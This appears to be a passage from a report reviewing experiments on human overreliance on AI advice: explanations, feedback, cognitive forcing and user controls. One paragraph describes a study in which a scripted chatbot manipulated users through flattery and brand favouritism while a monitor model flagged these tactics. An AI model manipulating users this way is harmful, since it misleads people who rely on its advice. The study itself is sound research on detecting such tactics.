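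Bansal and Wu's experiment was mainly about explanations. Several earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself, but in those studies the AI was more accurate than the people. In one about fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, people alone 51%, and people with the AI 75%. When the AI is more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their accuracy, even an explanation that is merely persuasive.

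Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where people and the model were about equally good. They used the beer and book reviews, plus logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 per group completed each task. Every group with AI help saw the recommended answer and the model's confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation: highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

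On beer reviews, workers who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model alone and 82% for people alone. Workers who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not reliably change overall accuracy on this task or the others. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, they made workers more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

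Better explanations didn't solve this. For the reviews, replacing the model's highlights with ones a person had chosen did not clearly improve accuracy. The researchers also tried giving reasons for both answers when the model was less confident. Workers then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

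### Checking has to cost less than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues think experiments like this one tested explanations that weren't worth using (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). They agree that people often accept wrong answers despite an explanation, but deny that this is inevitable.

In their account, a person who sees an AI's answer weighs several ways to proceed, not necessarily consciously. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort but sometimes gives a wrong result. Doing the task without help takes full effort. The effort of checking the answer depends partly on the explanation. People choose the option that seems to offer the best result for the effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking attractive when it wasn't before.

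Vasconcelos and colleagues set this out in words, but a simple formula makes it easier to see. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *v* the value of a right answer and *k* the cost of the effort needed to check. Accepting the AI's answer is worth *a* × *v* on average. Checking is worth *v* − *k*, assuming that it always leads to the right answer. So checking pays if

*k* < (1 − *a*) × *v*

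When an AI is right 80% of the time and the reward is 50 cents, a person should check its answer if the effort feels worth less than 10 cents. If the reward is one cent, the limit falls to 0.2 cents, so almost nobody should check.

An explanation matters when it lowers *k* from above the limit to below it, which happens when the task is hard but the explanation is easy to verify. On an easy task, *k* is already low and people can check without help. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, *k* stays high and people still won't check.

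Under this formula, checking also becomes less worthwhile as the model gets more accurate. At 98% accuracy, the same 50-cent reward justifies only one cent of effort. A designer who still wants people to check has to make checking easier or make it matter more to them.

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, reusing some participants' data across studies. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. In some groups the AI also showed its route, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

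| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the AI highlighted its route | Highlights reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340 | A highlighted route or written directions such as "left, up, right" | People overrelied less with highlights; written directions were no better than no explanation |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the explanation made a mistake | Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the route changed colour after crossing a wall |
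| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay participants would give up to have the explanation | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for highlights than for written directions |

The results fit the account well. The colour-change result is striking, but it comes from only 15 people, and that study had no preregistered prediction.

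The maze explanations were also unusually easy to check. Anyone can follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall, and in these studies the line for a wrong answer always did. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the model, but they don't let users check the answer this way, because it can be wrong even when the highlighted words are sensible ones to rely on. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems do not produce such ideal explanations, and that people may behave differently when a mistake could hurt someone than they do in a low-stakes puzzle.

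This partly reconciles the two studies. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging a review was too easy for explanations to save much effort, while the arguments for the LSAT questions were too hard to check. That would explain why the explanations didn't help Bansal's workers, but not why they did harm when the recommendation was wrong, because an explanation that nobody uses should have no effect. Some workers seem to have found the explanations persuasive.

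### Stated reasoning in radiology

A more recent experiment found a benefit among professionals. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

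Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than with the plain diagnosis (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2). Neither of the other formats clearly improved accuracy compared with working without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Whether it did depends on which format one compares it with:

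| Format | Model's accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63.3% to 80.0% |

(The ranges cover cases where the model's explanation was correct and cases where it was not.)

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were far better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list, but no better than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Rejecting errors therefore can't explain their advantage over the plain-diagnosis group. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate, and radiologists who saw the reasoning also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often. An advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, but it was no longer clear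 in cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

There were also few errors to learn from, because the model got only four of the 20 cases wrong with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, much as in the experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may look complete, so that a radiologist stops considering others. Designers who want to present alternatives should at least test whether users still consider options that aren't listed.

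### A wider set of studies

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies from the previous ten years, with 19,774 participants in total. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users, but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Very technical or very simple explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The effort people put into verifying the output seems to help more, so Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that encourage users to check for themselves.

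The review left out conference papers, which is a serious gap in this field. Bansal and colleagues' experiment, for example, appeared at a conference. But the review's conclusion fits the maze studies, where an explanation helped if people could use it to check the answer.

The best format may also depend on the user. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with a geography-guessing task, the effect of different kinds of explanation varied with people's openness and experience. This is a reason to test explanations on the people who will use them, but it is not yet enough to justify using a personality test to choose each user's explanation.

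### Feedback after the decision

Feedback lets users compare their decisions with what turned out to be right. Over many cases, they can learn where the model tends to fail and adjust how closely they check it.

In Bansal and colleagues' study, explaining the recommended answer raised workers' accuracy on book reviews by 5% when the recommendation was wrong, unlike on the other two tasks. This odd result may be due to the feedback workers got after every answer. Most people could recognise the model's mistakes on those reviews without help, and the researchers suggest that workers saw several clear mistakes and learned to rely on the model less. This is a guess, since every group got feedback.

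Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during practice. Pilot participants had behaved erratically until they got used to the AI, so everyone practised with it first and saw it make mistakes. The researchers then withheld feedback during the main test so that people's opinion of the AI would not change. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the maze studies cannot show how reliance develops over months of use.

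Feedback is harder to provide at work than in an experiment because the right answer may not be known for months, if ever. A lender finds out whether an approved borrower repaid the loan, but not whether a rejected applicant would have, so staff may never learn which refusals were wrong.

An accurate model also gives users few chances to learn where it fails. Suppose an agent handles 40 claims a day and the model is right 95% of the time, so it makes two errors a day. If one error in ten is of a particular kind, that kind comes up about once a working week, and the agent can learn from it only if someone notices it. Over the same week, the agent sees the model get 190 claims right, so the agent mostly learns from feedback to trust it.

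One bad mistake can have the opposite effect, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can damage trust considerably. Pooling examples from many reviewers and showing each type of error with its frequency would probably help. An agent could then learn from a colleague's mistake without assuming that a rare failure is common.

### Following the model more or judging it better

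A display can raise accuracy without helping anyone recognise an error, as the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows. They varied whether participants saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, and whether the AI explained its advice. This gave four versions of the display, with 60 participants each.

| Display | Followed right advice | Caught wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
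|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Appropriate reliance, shown in the last column, was 5.1 points higher with both additions than with the advice alone, but participants had not become better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice 9.6 points more often and caught wrong advice 8.4 points less often, which is close to what would happen if they had agreed with all advice more often. Agreeing more often raised appropriate reliance because three-quarters of the advice was right.

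The rise in following right advice is statistically clear, but the fall in catching errors is less certain. A test across all four displays found no reliable difference in how often people caught errors (*p* = 0.218). When Mishra and colleagues compared everyone who saw the separate assessments with everyone who did not, those who saw them caught errors less often (35.8% versus 41.9%, *p* = 0.040). They found no measurable change for explanations alone.

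Even the best group would have done better by copying the AI, which would have given them 75%.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the additions described how the AI had reached its advice but provided no new evidence about the car. By contrast, a person can check a highlighted route through a maze against the walls. The researchers also propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that users don't take agreement as reassurance. They did not test this, and it would help only if errors were more likely when the assessments conflicted.

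A designer who measured only overall accuracy would choose the display with both additions, but that display could lead to worse decisions if the AI became less accurate. I used the two rates and the accuracy formula to calculate the effect over 1,000 cases. When the AI is right 75% of the time, the richer display leads people to accept 72 more right outputs and miss 21 more wrong ones, for a net gain of 51 correct decisions. If the AI's accuracy fell to 40% and people kept behaving the same way, they would accept 38 more right outputs and miss 50 more wrong ones, for a net loss of 12.

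The relative harm of different mistakes can also reverse the result, even if accuracy stays at 75%. The richer display prevents 72 mistaken rejections but adds 21 missed errors. If missing an error does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output, the advice alone is better.

A designer should test a new display against the old one on cases with known answers, measuring how often users accept the model's correct outputs and how often they catch its errors. If the first rate rises and the second falls by a similar amount, the new display has made users more likely to agree with the model but no better at telling when it is right. Such a display may still be useful where the model is reliably better than its users but the organisation cannot let it decide alone.

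## Making users think before they accept an output

A traffic light or an explanation does not help a user who accepts the output without looking at it. Designers use cognitive forcing to make users reason about the case before they continue. In the experiment that first applied the method to AI advice, it raised the correction rate for wrong recommendations from 8% to 27% but did not improve people's decisions overall. Three later experiments found no clear benefit.

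### From diagnosis to AI advice

Doctors who reach a wrong diagnosis often know enough to reach the right one, but settle on an early impression or put the evidence together badly. O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, say such bias is an important source of diagnostic error and is hard to understand and teach.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, describe two ways medicine has tried to reduce clinicians' errors. Education uses courses and simulations to warn clinicians about typical errors in advance. Forcing intervenes while the clinician is deciding, through a checklist, a pause known as a diagnostic time-out, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. They cite studies in which forcing improved diagnosis more than education did.

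The usual explanation for this is dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized. It distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Fast thinking works well for most decisions, and experts depend on it, but it leads to predictable mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine each AI recommendation. They form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow it accordingly, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. Forcing should interrupt this habit and prompt slow thinking.

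Slower thinking can also reinforce a wrong first answer. *Thinking Twice* (2026) distinguishes *cognitive decoupling*, in which a person steps back from a first answer to consider others, from *rationalisation*, in which the person uses the extra effort to justify it. A benefits agent made to pause over a wrong condition code might look for a better one or just find a reason why the code fits.

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer another view of forcing. They treat reliance as a choice in which users weigh effort against reward, and forcing as a change in the effort each option takes. A user who has already worked out an answer has done most of the work of checking, so comparing it with the AI's takes little more. On this view, a pause by itself achieves nothing if checking the output would still take too much effort.

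### What the user has to do

Forcing takes several forms. In DWP's matching tool, they might look like this:

| Form | What the agent would meet |
|---|---|
| Answer first | The agent chooses a code, then sees the model's code and can switch to it |
| Wait | A "processing" message stays on the screen for 30 seconds before the model's code appears |
| Ask for the advice | The model's code stays hidden until the agent clicks a button |
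| Complete a partial explanation | The screen shows part of the reasoning behind the code, and the agent has to work out the rest |
| Give a reason | The agent must type why the code fits before approving it |

Answering first should prevent *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own judgement towards it. It also shows users when their answer differs from the model's, which may make them curious about why. A wait gives them time to form a guess to compare with the model's explanation. The button is the mildest form because users can click it without thinking. One argument for it is that people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for.

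Instead of requiring users to give a reason, a system can ask them questions. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which an AI phrased its assessments of arguments as questions. People who got these questions were better at judging the arguments than people who got ordinary explanations or no feedback. Designers have also tried using questions to make users think about AI agents' plans, as in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

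*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these designs still explain only the model's choice. If the model proposes renal failure for a claim about fatigue, the agent has to think harder but gets evidence only about renal failure. An agent who doubts the output still has to find the right answer without help.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of forcing with online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals in which one ingredient had far more carbohydrates than the rest. For each meal, they had to choose that ingredient and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten options.

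The researchers simulated an AI that correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient already low in them. A participant who looked at the photograph could therefore notice that the AI had missed, for example, the rice.

There were six conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's suggestions with an explanation, which gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each replacement
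- the same, with the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain
- the suggestions and explanation behind a button
- an unaided answer first, then the suggestions and explanation, with a chance to change the answer
- a 30-second wait before the suggestions and explanation

Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, with a different condition in each. The first meal in a block was for practice, and the AI was wrong about three of the other 12. The researchers recruited 260 people and analysed data from 199. They excluded 49 who repeatedly picked ingredients that were not on the plate, and 12 who had seen only designs that the paper does not report. The first exclusion is a sensible way to remove people who click at random, but it may also have removed some of the careless users whom forcing is meant to help.

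The main results combine the two ordinary AI displays and the three forcing designs:

| | No AI | Ordinary AI display | With forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

(The "no AI" figures in the first two rows are for the same meals without advice.)

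Forcing more than tripled the catch rate for the ingredient to remove, and people followed wrong advice on that choice 48% of the time instead of 64%. But forcing removed less than half of the harm from the wrong advice, and people still did much worse on the meals with wrong advice than people who had no AI.

Forcing also made no measurable difference to accuracy over all the meals, apparently because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With an ordinary display, accuracy was 56% overall and 8% when the AI was wrong, so it must have been about 72% when the AI was right. The same calculation gives about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 on the rest. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages and could be due to chance. But if the same gain and loss held elsewhere, forcing would lower overall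 accuracy with any model that was right more than about 79% of the time.

The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. Because every design included explanations, the experiment also can't show whether people used the explanations or would have done as well with the recommendation alone.

### What users thought, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary displays (2.95 compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder. They also trusted the forcing designs a little less and were a little less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance.

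The stronger evidence for a trade-off between a design's effectiveness and its popularity is that people who trusted a system more, or wanted to use it more, did worse when its advice was wrong. This correlation doesn't show that an effective design has to be unpopular, because people who trust an AI will tend to follow its wrong advice under any design.

The second drawback is that forcing may mainly help people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy mental effort. The researchers measured this trait with four questions and split participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the half that enjoyed effort more. In the other half, the share went from 3% to 6%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

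Both halves improved by a similar amount on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the benefit doesn't seem to have gone mainly to people who were already good at the task. People low in need for cognition did notice more of the AI's errors, but they less often went on to find the best replacement, and an interface that only makes people stop can't help them do that.

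The half that liked effort more also trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones and wanted to use them less. The other half rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people less inclined to effort might accept and benefit from stricter forcing, but they did not test this.

### A failing AI and 48 listeners

Until recently, the evidence favoured having users make their own decision before seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions in this order. Schlicker and colleagues preregistered the same prediction for their heart-sound experiment.

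Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each listened to 40 heart sound recordings, in four blocks of ten, and classified each one as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could listen again and change their answer. Everyone had read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers set its accuracy at 90% in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last.

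Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's classification did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where every AI classification was wrong, the group that answered first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's classification first.

This does not establish that answering first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. Calculated from the spread that Schlicker and colleagues report, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. Their test did find that the two groups' results changed differently over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037). The results show no sign of the benefit they had predicted.

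First answers stayed about equally accurate through all four blocks, so the participants had not become worse at hearing murmurs. Forcing had produced independent judgement, as intended, but participants gave up right answers after seeing wrong ones.

Only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

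The experiment was harsh in some ways. The system's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, which is unlikely to happen with a clinical system. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as a further clue that something was wrong, and this confusing display may explain part of the result. All participants went through the blocks in the same order. They had no patient to examine and little information apart from the sound, and almost half had no professional experience. But they worked in a quiet room without other demands on their attention, which should have made errors easier to notice than on a ward.

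### Biased advice, partial answers and written replies

Forcing designs also failed in the violence-risk study by Vejandla and colleagues. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. None of the three designs reduced the effect of the bias, and they failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition.

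Biased advice may be especially hard to correct by making users think first. If an AI overestimates the risk for one group of patients, each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. The pattern appears only when someone compares many patients, so thinking harder about one patient won't reveal it.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though the results varied with task difficulty and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). Poonsiriwong and colleagues, describing the same study, note that full explanations reduced overreliance more. People can easily check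 a complete path, so leaving part of it out may add work without making them more careful.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested written replies to warnings in an experiment with 150 participants, who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot followed a script of manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring one brand. For some participants, a separate model monitored the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected a tactic. One group only had to read the warning, and another also had to write a response.

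| Group | How often people followed the manipulative advice |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning and written reply | 63.0% |

The plain warning worked. The result for the written reply was not statistically different from either of the others, so writing a reply may have reduced the benefit or made no difference, but nothing suggests that it helped. Each group had only 30 people, and following bad advice had no real consequences. The researchers suspect that composing a reply distracts people from the message they should be examining, or that people use the reply to justify what they already wanted to do, but the researchers did not measure either.

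*Who Does What?* points to other work in which forcing made automation bias worse or contributed to alert fatigue among physicians.

### Paying people to be right

Perhaps users would think without being forced if they had more reason to. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In a well-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

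In three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total, Shaw and Nave found that people whose AI was accurate were much more accurate themselves than people whose AI was faulty. The effect size (Cohen's *h*) was 0.81, about as large as the gap between 30% and 70%. They call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Using the AI also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

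In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each right answer and gave them feedback on each puzzle. This improved performance overall, but a faulty AI still reduced accuracy. Because participants received both together, the experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback. Payment can encourage checking, as it did in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but it doesn't give people the ability to tell that a particular answer is wrong.

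People who trusted AI more, and those with lower need for cognition or lower fluid intelligence, surrendered more. Those low in need for cognition also gained less from forcing in the meal experiment. A designer therefore can't assume that the people who overrely most will benefit most from forcing.

### Why the results conflict

The tasks may explain much of the difference. In the meal experiment, a participant could catch the error by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph. Paths and spelling are also easy to check. A heart sound is harder to check, because someone who hears a murmur and sees the label "normal" can only listen again. The AI in that experiment gave no reasons for its classification, so people who answered first and then saw that it disagreed had no reasoning to examine. This favours the explanation based on the effort of checking over the idea that any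 interruption helps, but the evidence comes from a handful of studies that differed in many other ways.

Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results, so their study doesn't support the idea that forcing works only on novices. The meal and heart-sound experiments could suggest that idea, because the first used lay people and the second used medical professionals and students. But Schlicker and colleagues had only 11 experienced doctors, so their study is a weak test of it.

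A better candidate is what participants believed about the AI. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and has read that the AI is right 96% of the time. There are only two possible answers, so when the two disagree, one of them must be right. If their errors are independent, the chance that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 86%

The physician should switch. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the same formula gives 20%, and the physician should keep the first answer. Switching was reasonable given what participants had been told, but that information was wrong. Thinking more about each heart sound would not have corrected that error. Schlicker and colleagues also suspect that the 96% figure led people to overestimate the system, but they gave it to everyone, so they could not test its effect.

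Participants' self-confidence seems to have mattered too. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's label, confidence in their first answers fell over the session, although their accuracy did not. It also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. This may be because they noticed every disagreement with the AI and took it as evidence of their own mistakes. People who saw the label first could interpret the sound to fit it and might never have noticed a conflict. Schlicker and colleagues describe their analysis of confidence as exploratory.

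The personal-finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues shows the reverse problem. Everyone answered first in that study too, and the self-rated experts who always got advice usually did not switch to it, although it was correct. No group saw the advice first, so the order may not be the cause. Still, once users have committed to an answer, whether they change it depends heavily on their confidence, which is a poor guide to accuracy. When users answer first, confident ones can keep a wrong answer and hesitant ones can abandon a correct one.

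### How much does the effect teach?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, writes on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog that studies of forcing disappointed her because they seem to show only that people decide better when interrupted. If an interruption is enough to solve a problem, she argues, people were not thinking in the first place. She thinks the harder problems are those where people reason deliberately from mistaken beliefs.

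In the heart-sound experiment, participants listened, formed a judgement and weighed it against a system that they wrongly believed to be 96% accurate, so another reminder to think would probably not have helped.

Hullman accepts that forcing may have a large effect compared with other things a designer could try. A comment under the post, apparently also hers, proposes using it as a baseline that any new explanation or display should have to beat, since making people stop shows how much attention alone can achieve. To judge an explanation, for example, a researcher could compare it with a bare recommendation that people see only after answering for themselves. If the two did equally well, the explanation's content would have added nothing. The meal experiment did not include a group that received a bare recommendation in this way.

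### When each form is worth its cost

Forcing users to think before every decision is rarely worthwhile. In the earlier example, a model is right in 90% of 1,000 cases. If forcing has the effects estimated from the meal experiment, it raises the catch rate by 19 percentage points and lowers the correct acceptance rate by 5 points. Reviewers who must wait 30 seconds on every case would then catch 19 more errors, but they would also reject 45 more correct outputs and wait more than eight hours in total.

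If the wait applies only to the 200 cases in which the model is least confident, which contain 60 of the errors, reviewers catch about 11 more errors and reject 7 more correct outputs. The total waiting time drops to an hour and 40 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because the effects on professionals could be quite different. But they support a proposal by Buçinca and colleagues to use forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, based on both the model's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also treats need for cognition as relevant to how a system adapts its support to each user.

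Answering first is the slowest form of forcing, because the reviewer does the whole task. It makes most sense for serious decisions where reviewers are good at the task without help and can see why the model disagrees. They should also know the model's recent accuracy on cases like theirs, since a figure from before launch may be out of date. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first may help people keep their skills. It also records what reviewers would have decided alone, so an organisation can compare those first answers with the final ones on a random sample of cases and learn whether the model is improving decisions. That knowledge may justify the extra time even if forcing itself does not help.

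A mandatory wait is simple to build but hard to justify, because a 30-second delay on every case would take an hour a day from a reviewer who handles 120 cases. A delay is worth trying only when the reviewer has something to examine in the meantime, such as the claimant's own description, and when it is rare enough not to become routine.

Hiding the advice behind a button delays users by a second or two. It suits professionals who can often decide alone and would resent unwanted suggestions. If nearly everyone clicks before reading the case, the button no longer makes users think before they see the advice. Designers can detect this by measuring the time between opening a case and clicking.

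Partial explanations suit tasks where users can work out the missing part and learn something about the answer by doing so. Designers should show the complete explanation when it lets users spot an error at a glance.

It is best to require a reason only for a few consequential decisions, such as refusing a payment. Asking why the output is right invites people to defend it. Asking what evidence would count against it might work better, though none of these experiments compared the two questions. On timing, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people disregarded warnings that interrupted a task but paid much more attention to the same warnings at a quieter moment. A question about a claim should therefore appear after the agent has finished reading the claim.

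When an AI is biased, having it flag features of a case instead of recommending a decision may work better than any of these measures. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

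## Letting users change, reject or reverse an output

A user who spots a wrong output needs a way to act on it. Products offer controls at several points, from settings that apply before the model produces anything to a request for another person to take over. Each control depends on what the underlying system can do, and each has limits.

| Control | What the system must be able to do | When it comes too late |
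|---|---|---|
| Set preferences in advance | Turn the setting into a real difference in later outputs | After the model has produced the output that the user wanted to avoid |
| Edit an output | Accept a partial change and pass the new version to everything that uses it | After someone has copied or sent the original |
| Reject an output | Handle the case without the model's answer | After the output has taken effect |
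| Stop an action | Halt partway and leave everything in a safe state | After an irreversible step |
| Undo an action | Keep the earlier state and a record of what has used the output | After someone outside the system has relied on it |
| Ask for another person to decide | Hold the case and reach someone with the time and authority to decide it | After the decision was due |

Preferences are hard to set well because users have to predict what they will want. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm‑based services*, adds that they must also translate their values into whatever parameters the system offers. Someone who wants less upsetting news may find only sliders for how recent and how popular the stories are, which won't help much. Professional forecasters may find this easier. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research suggesting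 that letting users choose the model or adjust its settings can make them more satisfied and reduce the changes they make later. People did not always pick the best model but were often good at avoiding the worst.

A reject button can be useless if there is no way to process a case after its output is rejected. Suppose a benefits agent can reject the model's condition code, but the claim can't proceed without a code. An agent who knows that the code is wrong but can't find the right one will probably accept it. The software needs a "none of these" option, and someone has to handle the claims marked that way.

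Stopping an action halfway can cause problems. If an official halts a batch of payments, the system needs a record of which claimants it has already paid, or it may pay them twice when it restarts. Stopping safely is harder with AI agents that carry out long sequences of actions.

Some undo buttons work by delaying the action. An email program can't remove a message from someone else's inbox, so "undo send" usually waits a few seconds before sending. A benefits office could likewise hold a refusal letter until the end of the day. The delay also makes the affected person wait, so it is a poor way to handle an urgent payment. If the output has already spread, the correction has to go everywhere the output went. Changing a code on the claim does little good if a medical assessor is working from a copy with the old code.

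A reviewer who doubts an output but doesn't know the right answer can refer it to another person. The affected person may also have a legal right to contest the decision, but usually only after it has been made.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

In three experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. Participants predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts, and participants learned that it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more money for more accurate predictions.

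In the first two experiments, with 288 and 816 participants, most people had to choose before they started between using the model for all 20 students and relying on their own forecasts. The researchers varied how much they could change if they chose the model:

| Experiment | Changes allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32% |
| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
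| 2 | None | 47% |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

A limit of two percentiles attracted almost as many people as a limit of ten, even though two is very little compared with an average error of 17.5. On average, people with a limit of two changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles, and those with a limit of ten changed them by only 5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control but are not very sensitive to how much they get.

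People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than people who couldn't, because more of them used it. The third experiment better shows whether the adjustments themselves helped, because the researchers assigned each of the 818 participants a method for the first ten forecasts. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged were more accurate than those who could change them freely, and about as accurate as those who could change them by up to ten percentiles.

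Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts:

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |
| Model with unlimited changes | 20.25 |
| Model unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |

The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, and people who chose different methods may have differed in other ways. But limiting adjustments clearly prevented some of the damage that free adjustment did.

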